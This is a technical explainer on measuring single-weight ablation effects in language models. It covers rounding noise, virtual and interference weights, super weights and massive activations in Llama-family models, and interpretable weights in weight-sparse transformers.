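Yuan and colleagues report that, after identical preceding text, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% in one BF16 run and 46.64% in another. If "know" is the correct token, this noise changes the loss by 0.065 nats. They chose this example because the two runs produced different words there, so the noise is probably larger than usual. But noise of even 0.01 nats per token would raise the number of tokens needed in the first example from 3.8 million to about 38 billion. Khatri found no systematic direction in the shifts, which suggests that averaging would reduce this noise, but only slowly.

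Researchers can avoid much of this noise by running both models on the same fixed text, with the same batches, hardware and software. Fixed text is better because generated texts soon diverge. When Khatri changed the batch size in BF16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens for 25% of them. These steps don't cancel every rounding error, because once the ablation has altered one value, later sums may round up where they previously rounded down.

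FP32 makes these errors much smaller. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged between settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

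*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes two checks that suit ablations. One is a null test, which compares two sets of results from the same model and should find no difference. The other is a positive control, a change already known to have an effect. For a weight ablation, the null test could compare runs of the intact model at two batch sizes to measure the rounding noise. The positive control could be the removal of a weight already known to have a large effect.

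### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic tested thousands of weights on a billion tokens each. They could do this because their transformer has only one layer and 2.9 million parameters. These were virtual weights, the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another, rather than weights stored in the model.

For example, the model converts the input token "IN" into a vector of 256 numbers, and its final matrix has 256 numbers for each possible output token. Multiplying the vector for "IN" by the numbers for "E" and adding the products gives the amount that "IN" contributes directly to the logit of "E". This amount is one virtual weight, which the network doesn't store.

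The rewritten model has 5,120 input units (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 features and 4,096 output logits. The features come from a transcoder, a second network that Turner and colleagues trained to imitate the transformer's neuron layer using units that are easier to interpret. Virtual weights connect inputs to logits, inputs to features, and features to logits. Connections from inputs also have versions that pass through each of the four attention heads, and another set of virtual weights determines how strongly one input attends to another. There are 331 million virtual weights in total. Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's remaining error back at every token, so the rewritten model reproduces the original's output.

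The model has 21 million direct connections from inputs to logits alone, but they all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Training can't set each connection separately, so making the useful ones large also gives others values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

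effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

The vector a contains the amount the weight adds to each logit, Var_p is the variance of these amounts across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities, and E is the average over the text. The formula estimates, to second order, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. If a virtual weight w feeds only one logit, whose token has probability p, the formula becomes ½w² E[s² p(1 − p)], where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from. Turner and colleagues calculated this score for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

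A weight's helpfulness is the average change in loss when it is removed, so a positive value means the weight improves predictions. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, except for weights that feed a logit directly, where an exact formula applies. Helpfulness was therefore measured for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens for each.

### A large weight with no use

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit favours "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

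The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because other parts of the model suppress "utions" so strongly that its probability stays negligible. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens are upper-case continuations that make sense after "IN".

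The exact formula for the loss change shows how a large weight can matter so little. Suppose one weight adds 5 to the logit of a token that has a probability of one in a million and is never correct. Removing it lowers the loss by about 10⁻⁶ nats. Another weight adds only 0.1 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.3 and is correct 30% of the time. Removing it raises the average loss by about 0.001 nats, a change about a thousand times as large from a weight one-fiftieth the size.

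Effectiveness varies by about 10 orders of magnitude across all the direct weights from "IN" to the logits. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, so the difference in size accounts for a factor of only about 9. The probabilities of the target tokens when "IN" appears account for most of the rest.

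Some large weights are useful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights all improve the predictions. Another feature responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the useful ones. Size is therefore an unreliable guide, and effectiveness is a better measure of how much a weight matters than of whether it helps.

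### Results from a billion tokens per weight

Of the 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% were dead (removing them changed nothing), and the remaining weights, about 40%, had negative averages. Elsewhere, the study reports 6,750 weights with nonzero helpfulness, which implies that 13.1% were dead.

These percentages alone are weak evidence, because pure noise would also make about half of the live weights look helpful. The confidence intervals are more informative. If none of the 7,765 weights had an effect, about 390 intervals (5%) would still exclude zero by chance, but Turner and colleagues found that tens of percent of the sample were helpful with intervals that excluded zero. The positive effects also had a larger total, 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats compared with 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ for the negative ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1. In every group of connections, the most effective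 weights were helpful, and the top one had at least 10 times the effect of any harmful weight.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning than using the effectiveness ranking. But even with the effectiveness ranking, performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights were left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

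The pruning results show how much tests of single weights can miss. Removing 70% of the weights, or 232 million, raises the loss by an average of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per weight. By the 7.7/m rule, detecting one effect of that size would take around 170 billion tokens. Tests on a billion tokens would show almost no effect for nearly all of these weights, even though removing them together raises the loss by an easily measured amount.

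### No effect, too small to matter, or not resolved

A confidence interval may include zero only because the test used too little text, though people often conclude that the weight does nothing. It is also a mistake to treat every interval that excludes zero as important, since with enough tokens a researcher can detect an effect far too small to matter.

Turner and colleagues separate these cases with a region of practical equivalence, a range from −ε to ε within which they treat an effect as practically zero. They call a weight positive if the whole 95% interval for its effect is above ε, negative if it is all below −ε, and practically zero if it is all inside the range. They call any other weight uncertain.

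The result depends on the choice of ε. One value they use is a virtual weight's average share of the model's improvement over random guessing, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. They also consider thresholds from a millionth to a ten-thousandth of the total improvement, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ nats. The table shows invented results in billionths of a nat and uses the first value, so ε is 15.

| Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
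|---|---|---|
| 0 at every token | none | No effect on the tokens tested |
| 1 | −4 to 6 | Too small to matter, direction unknown |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | Helpful, but too small to matter |
| 10 | −30 to 50 | Not resolved |
| 20 | 10 to 30 | Helpful, but possibly too small to matter |
| 50 | 30 to 70 | Helpful enough to matter |

Showing that an effect is too small to matter can take more data than finding a larger one. If the per-token spread is 10⁻⁴ nats and the estimate is exactly zero, it takes about 170 million independent tokens for the interval to fit inside this region. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds before the experiment so that researchers can't choose a threshold to suit the result.

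Even a measured effect of exactly zero applies only to the text tested. If removing a weight changes nothing on a billion independent tokens, the 95% upper limit on how often removing it has an effect is still about 3 tokens in a billion. The network's structure can justify a stronger claim. For example, if a neuron can never activate, removing one of its outgoing weights has no effect on any input.

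### Gains and losses behind a near-zero average

An average effect near zero can also come from larger effects that cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted the change in loss separately for batches of 16,384 tokens. The values for a single weight typically spread widely on both sides of zero, even when their average was clearly positive. Removing a weight that helps on average therefore still improves the predictions on some batches.

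Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.01 nats on one token in 10,000 and lowers it by about 10⁻⁶ nats on every other token. The average effect is zero, so averaging over more text won't reveal it. If the spread on the rare tokens is 0.02 nats, testing about 16 independent examples of those tokens alone gives an even chance of detecting the effect.

The researcher has to find those tokens first, but choosing the ones with the largest loss increases will make any weight appear to have an effect. A fair test uses one set of texts to define the context and another to measure the loss change. Effectiveness or KL divergence can show where to look, because opposite changes don't cancel in either measure.

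### What carries over to stored weights

A researcher can pair the tokens, correct for documents and multiple tests, and set a region of practical equivalence for any number in a network, including a stored weight. Turner and colleagues' percentages and pruning curve don't carry over to stored weights, because they are for virtual weights, which can be ablated individually only in the rewritten model. In the original matrices, changing one of the 256 numbers for "IN" to reduce its connection to "utions" would also change its connections to nearly all the other logits, to the features and to the attention heads.

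The share of harmful weights is especially unlikely to carry over. At a minimum of the training loss, the loss has zero slope and nonnegative curvature with respect to each stored weight, so to second order, removing one can't lower the average training loss. Training doesn't adjust virtual weights separately, so the slope for a virtual weight can stay far from zero, which is how the connection from "IN" to "utions" can remain large and harmful.

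Stored weights may also be easier to measure, since each one contributes to thousands of virtual weights. A stored parameter's average share of the improvement is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 4.5 million independent tokens, compared with about 500 million for a virtual weight's average share.

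## When does one weight decide everything?

Zeroing one weight of a large language model usually changes the loss by too little to measure reliably. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first known case of a single weight whose removal stops a model from producing coherent text, and called it a super weight. In Llama-7B, it is in layer 2 (counting from 0), at row 3968, column 7003 of the down projection, the matrix of the neurons' outgoing weights. It therefore determines how much neuron 7003 adds to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream.

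Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on seven zero-shot tests, which give the model no worked examples, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perfect predictor would score 1. For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
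| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Zeroing the super weight raised the loss by about 5.4 nats, compared with 0.07 nats for zeroing the other 7,000 weights together. Mean accuracy understates the damage because guessing already scores about 30% on these tests. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage instead of choosing between given answers, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

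### From one weight to the whole output

The super weight's influence starts with an unusually large activation. In neuron 7003, the gate and up factors multiply to give a value far above those of most other neurons, typically on the first token of a text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, worked out how a gated neuron can produce such a value. Suppose one input coordinate x is much larger than the rest, and the neuron's gate and up weights for it are g and u. If gx is large and positive, the activation is approximately

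a ≈ g u x²

Doubling x then quadruples the activation. Mao and colleagues studied this in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model, where the input that matters is coordinate 894 in layer 1. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. The layer can turn an input like this into outputs of about 400. When they fed the layer random vectors, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced the huge outputs, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. By contrast, if a neuron has 4,096 independent contributions of similar size, losing any one of them hardly matters.

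In Llama-7B, the large activation then passes through a large outgoing weight. Their product makes up most of what the layer adds to coordinate 3968, and zeroing the super weight reduces the value there by 75%.

The value stays at coordinate 3968 through the later layers because they only add to the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described such "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* before Yu and colleagues traced them to individual weights. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median activation is 0.2. Massive activations in this model appear on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and they vary little between texts.

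Massive activations strongly affect attention. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see, even if none is useful. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, heads put most of this weight on the tokens that carry them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

At the output, the super weight lowers the probability of stopwords, which are common words and punctuation marks with little meaning. Without it, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, full stops five times and commas ten times, averaged over 500 prompts. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. It is still unclear how losing a massive activation leads to more stopwords.

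Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the massive activation by zeroing the weight and then restoring the activation where it first appears. This raised mean accuracy to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's scores match the intact model's to the last digit, which could be a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, a recovery of about 10% when measured in nats. The weight affects coordinate 3968 at every token, so some of the remaining damage may come from tokens that the restoration did not cover.

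### Matching coordinates

To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. They zero that weight and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, while Phi-3-mini had six, the highest count. Super weights in the same model often share a row. For example, the three in Llama-30B come from three neurons that all feed coordinate 5633.

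Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found the same neurons while studying a different problem, why language models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. They ranked neurons by how much each adds to the residual stream at the first token, then zeroed the top candidates. They called a neuron a "sink neuron" if zeroing it shrank the abnormally large vectors at repeated tokens.

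| Model | Super weight (row, column) | Coordinates with massive activations | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3968, 7003 | not listed | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2533, 7890 | 1415, 2533 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4743, 7678 | 2100, 4743 | not listed |
| Mistral-7B | 2070, 7310 | not listed | 7310, 8572 |

The rows match the coordinates that Sun and colleagues found, and the columns match the neurons that Yona and colleagues found, so super weights are unlikely to be an artefact of one search method. The table also shows that a super weight is often only part of the mechanism. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the mechanism also involves a second coordinate and a second neuron.

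### The ten-model replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models. In five of the models, they zeroed the weights at coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
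| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Only the Mistral-7B result comes from zeroing a single weight. In the other four models the researchers zeroed between two and six weights together, so those results don't show that any single weight would have been enough. Yu and colleagues' published table of coordinates has no entry for Llama-3-8B, and it lists four super weights for OLMo-7B, of which the replication zeroed two. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, probably because the test only requires the model to rank four fixed answers, which it can do even when the text it generates is badly damaged.

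Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates for the other five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), so they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down projections. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in every case. They conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but this part of the experiment can't establish that because they chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of very large weights from Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm. A weight's effect depends on both its size and the activation it multiplies. The null result shows that size alone is a poor way to find super weights, and leaves open whether these five models have any.

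The replication answered one criticism of the original method, that it relied on a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. The next most consistent position did so in only 63.3% of them. A consistent spike doesn't prove that a weight is critical, though, and the ablation covered only two weights in this model.

### Newer models

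No one seems to have published a spike-based ablation of those five models. The nearest evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues found that when coordinate 894 is large, a single hidden unit, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients that determine the layer's output. Its outgoing weights, like the massive activations, are concentrated in a few coordinates. So this model has a neuron much like neuron 7003, even though removing the model's two largest weights was harmless. The obvious test would be to zero the largest outgoing weights of unit 1417.

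Removing one weight might still have only a mild effect. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for small sets of activations whose removal wrecks the output. They call these "neurons", but each is a single activation in some component, usually the down projection, so masking one differs from removing a hidden unit with all its weights. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, they found a set of four such activations.

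| Activations masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The effects of masking each of the four activations separately add up to about 0.09 nats, while masking all four together has an effect of about 11.4 nats, more than 100 times as large. The collapse here therefore depends on a very small group of activations rather than any single one. Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly. The collapse in both models was nearly the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which rules out rounding error as the cause.

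*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes both images and text. Masking four units at the down projections, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, raised perplexity by up to four orders of magnitude. Masking the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design: each layer contains many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. The down projections of these "super experts" produce extreme values that become massive activations, and removing the experts destroys the attention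 sinks.

In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the spike method to several mixture-of-experts models. Every model had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Its super weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Those experts make up about 0.046% of the model, whereas three weights make up about one ten-billionth of it.

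Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a spike in these models only suggests which weight to test. Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE differs because its training balances work among its experts over larger batches of text, which lets each expert specialise more. Checking this would require training models with both larger and smaller balancing batches, which nobody has reported doing.

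### What the collapse says about neuron 7003

The collapse of Llama-7B shows that the model, as trained, depends on the connection from neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 to work normally. The evidence on massive activations counts against the further conclusion that the neuron stores grammar, the ability to form sentences, or some essential concept.

Sun and colleagues ablated the massive activations themselves in two Llama-2 models, setting them to zero in one test and to their average values in another.

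| | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Since the averages work as well as the real values, these activations act as a constant that the later layers depend on, much like a bias. In Li and Janson's terms, the collapse after zero ablation comes almost entirely from spoofing, not deletion. Sun and colleagues trained models with extra attention parameters that could serve as this constant, and those models didn't develop massive activations, so a network can keep the constant elsewhere if its design allows it.

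These experiments ablate the activation, and the neuron has 4,095 other outgoing weights. Yona and colleagues did ablate all of neuron 7003 in Llama-7B. The vectors at the first token and at repeated tokens shrank, but they report only the vectors' lengths. No one seems to have published the loss or accuracy of Llama-7B without neuron 7003. Ablating it would remove the super weight's contribution along with everything else the neuron adds, so a collapse is likely, but its size is unknown.

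In another experiment, they tried to stop the failures on repeated words by fixing the neuron's value on every token after the first to its value on the second token. Llama-7B's scores on five benchmarks changed by between −1.83 and +0.26 percentage points. The small changes on these benchmarks suggest that the neuron doesn't store knowledge about words or grammar, because if it did, its response to later tokens should matter. Their code, which is for Llama-2, fixes only the neuron's up factor, so the gate can still vary.

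This is hard to reconcile with the restoration test by Yu and colleagues. If the neuron matters mainly on the first token, restoring the massive activation there should have repaired most of the damage. The two experiments differ in several ways. For example, one sets the neuron's contribution on later tokens to zero, while the other sets it to a typical small value. Nobody seems to have run them side by side.

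Researchers also disagree about attention sinks. Yu and colleagues found that the sinks remained after they removed the super weights, while Wesel found that attention to the first token decreased in Qwen3-MoE. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing everything that the first layer's neurons add to the first token of Llama-3-8B eliminates its sinks. These findings may differ because zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B leaves a quarter of the massive activation in place. A quarter of the 2,600 in Llama-2-7B would still be thousands of times the median. The remaining value could be large enough to attract attention but still wrong for the later layers.

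### Repairing OLMo-1B without the weight

A small informal experiment on OLMo-1B tested whether the function lost by removing one weight can be recovered only by restoring that weight. An independent researcher zeroed one of the model's two known super weights, in row 1764 and column 1710 of the layer 1 down projection. The loss on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 2.86 to 7.97 nats, and the model began to repeat itself, continuing "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" over and over.

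The researcher then froze the model and trained a patch, a list of 8,192 numbers to add to row 1764. Training took 400 steps on a laptop and pushed the damaged model's predictions towards the intact model's. The loss fell to 3.23 nats, about 93% of the way back to the intact model's loss, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

The patch spread the repair over many columns, although it could have restored the missing weight in column 1710. As a vector, the patch was nearly three times as long as the original row and pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model noticeably worse. Other neurons can therefore supply most of what coordinate 1764 needs, at least after training. The single weight is also decisive only in the model's current coordinates, because rotating the residual stream would divide the same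 connection among many weights.

The experiment was one run on one model with a small sample of text. Every part of the repair fed the same residual coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could do without that coordinate. The other weights didn't make up for the loss in the ablation itself, and retraining shows only what they can learn to do.

The same researcher noticed that the damaged model's predictions had changed most on words such as "lobster", "crab" and "North Sea", and tentatively suggested that the super weight supports a feature for marine life. The collapse can't support that conclusion, because when an ablation disrupts predictions on nearly all text, predictions on some words will change most whatever the weight does. A fair test would measure the loss on new marine and non-marine texts, and compare the gap between them with the gap produced by other ablations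 that do as much damage overall.

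## Can a single weight have a function of its own?

If a weight had a function of its own, removing it would affect predictions in only one recognisable kind of context. Removing Llama-7B's super weight makes the model collapse, which doesn't show that the weight has any particular function, and removing most other weights has effects too small to measure. The best evidence for weights with their own functions comes from small transformers that researchers trained to have very few connections.

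### Training a network with few connections

OpenAI researchers introduced these models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes its gradient. They also limited the number of nonzero biases and token embedding values, and applied a milder limit to activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

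In such a network, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes training less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates, as happens in superposition. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the team, describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that the network has no interference weights.

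Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their search removes nodes rather than weights. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual coordinate. Every nonzero weight is an edge between two nodes. Each node has a mask of 1 or 0, and a 0 mean-ablates the node at every token. They trained the masks to reduce both task loss and circuit size, with a target loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so they used the slope of a smooth curve during training.

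At any given task loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it favours the matching quote.

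Sparsity makes the models worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes keeping models interpretable beyond that size as a challenge.

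The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges between them, and the circuit uses only nine. Studying one task therefore doesn't show what the other 32 do, or whether the nine also matter for other tasks.

### A rule for when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing a task. They pick a nonzero weight in a neuron layer and look for the contexts in which it matters, anywhere in text like the model's training data. The procedure is automatic:

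1. Zero the weight and record the KL divergence at every token.
2. Take the tokens with the highest KL divergence, enough to account for 90% of the total, and show them to a language model with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Have the language model write a short Python function that returns true where the weight matters. Collect 100 of these rules.
4. For each rule, zero the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and measure the loss. Then zero it everywhere except where the rule is false, and measure the loss again.

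Let CE₀ be the intact model's average loss and ΔCE the increase from zeroing the weight everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight is present only where rule f is true, and CE_¬f the loss when it is present only where f is false. Then

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse(f) = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

score(f) = min(recovery(f), 1 − inverse(f))

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half the tokens.

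Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3004, so ΔCE is 0.0004, and the rule being tested is "the current token is a digit". Keeping the weight only on digits gives a loss of 2.30004, so recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.0004 = 0.90. Keeping it everywhere except on digits gives a loss of 2.30034, so the inverse is 1 − 0.00034/0.0004 = 0.15. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.85, so the weight passes if digits make up less than half of the text. A rule that is true at a random 30% of tokens would restore about 30% of the effect and score about 0.3. Because a rule must be true at less than half of tokens to pass, guessing can't be expected to score above 0.5.

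In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's examples, recovery and inverse add up to almost exactly 1, so the inverse adds little information. We would expect this if a weight mostly affects predictions at the tokens where it acts, because restoring it at some tokens would then leave the effect of removing it at the others unchanged. A rule that is always true gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, and only the limit on coverage excludes it.

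One weight in the OpenAI model, which feeds neuron 1203 in block 6, passes almost perfectly. Zeroing it changes the average loss by 0.00042 nats. The language model's rule for this weight is that the current token is "import" or "from", two Python keywords. The rule's recovery is 100% and its inverse is 0%.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four small transformers. The first was OpenAI's sparse code model, in which about 99% of the weights are zero. The second and third, one sparse and one dense, were trained on simple stories and came from Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

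A rule can fit accidents of the text used to write it, so they divided each body of text into 12 slices. They used one slice to write and choose the rule, one for a single test on new text, and the other ten for a stricter "robust" test. To pass the robust test, a weight's average score over the ten slices must be at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

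| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The OpenAI model's rate is about three times Pythia's on the text that produced the rules and nearly 40 times Pythia's on the robust test. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models depended on which text the researchers used. When the researchers changed the text, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

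The exact percentages are less reliable than the order of the models. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had other language models write the rules, the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order stayed the same. The columns may also cover different samples of weights. If the published standard errors are ordinary sampling errors, the OpenAI model's 35.3% comes from about 150 weights and its 15.0% from about 440, so the stricter test may not explain the whole drop.

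The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31% of weights, without specifying which weights are counted. No column of the results matches this range. The closest figures in the text are for nonzero weights with large effects. Up to 20–30% of these pass in the sparse models, and about a quarter of those that change the loss by at least 10⁻⁴ nats are robustly interpretable. The abstract's range therefore probably excludes the many weights with small effects, while 15.0% and 9.6% are shares of all sampled nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which seems to be an earlier version, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, both for one new slice.

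All of these figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count every zero weight as explained because it does nothing. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a robust rule, the weights with a robust rule make up 0.15% of the total.

Effect size accounts for some of the difference between sparse and dense models. In all four models, single-weight effects cover about four orders of magnitude, from above 10⁻³ nats to below 10⁻⁶. Near the noise floor of 10⁻⁶, ΔCE is mostly measurement error, so dividing by it can give a useless rule a high score by accident. The dense models have few weights with effects above 10⁻⁴, and the Pythia sample had none. A dense weight may therefore fail because it has no simple function, or because its effect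 is too small for the test to find one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also do better among weights with similar effects, which suggests that small effects aren't the only reason.

### What a rule leaves out

You can't tell what a neuron computes just from a rule for when one of its weights matters, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. The language model wrote separate rules for the nine nonzero input weights of their number neuron, some for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. These rules are more specific than the label "detects digits", but they only cover the neuron's inputs. A second neuron with the same nine inputs but opposite outgoing weights could have identical rules for its input weights, even if one neuron made a closing bracket more likely after a number and the other made it less likely.

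A rule may not be specific to its weight. Zeroing a weight has no effect where its input coordinate is zero, so if that coordinate is active only on "import" and "from", every weight that reads from it could get the same rule, whichever neuron it feeds. We could check this by comparing each rule with one based on the coordinate's activity alone. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't appear to report that comparison. But *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) quotes an early account of the project that mentions examining the units at both ends of each weight.

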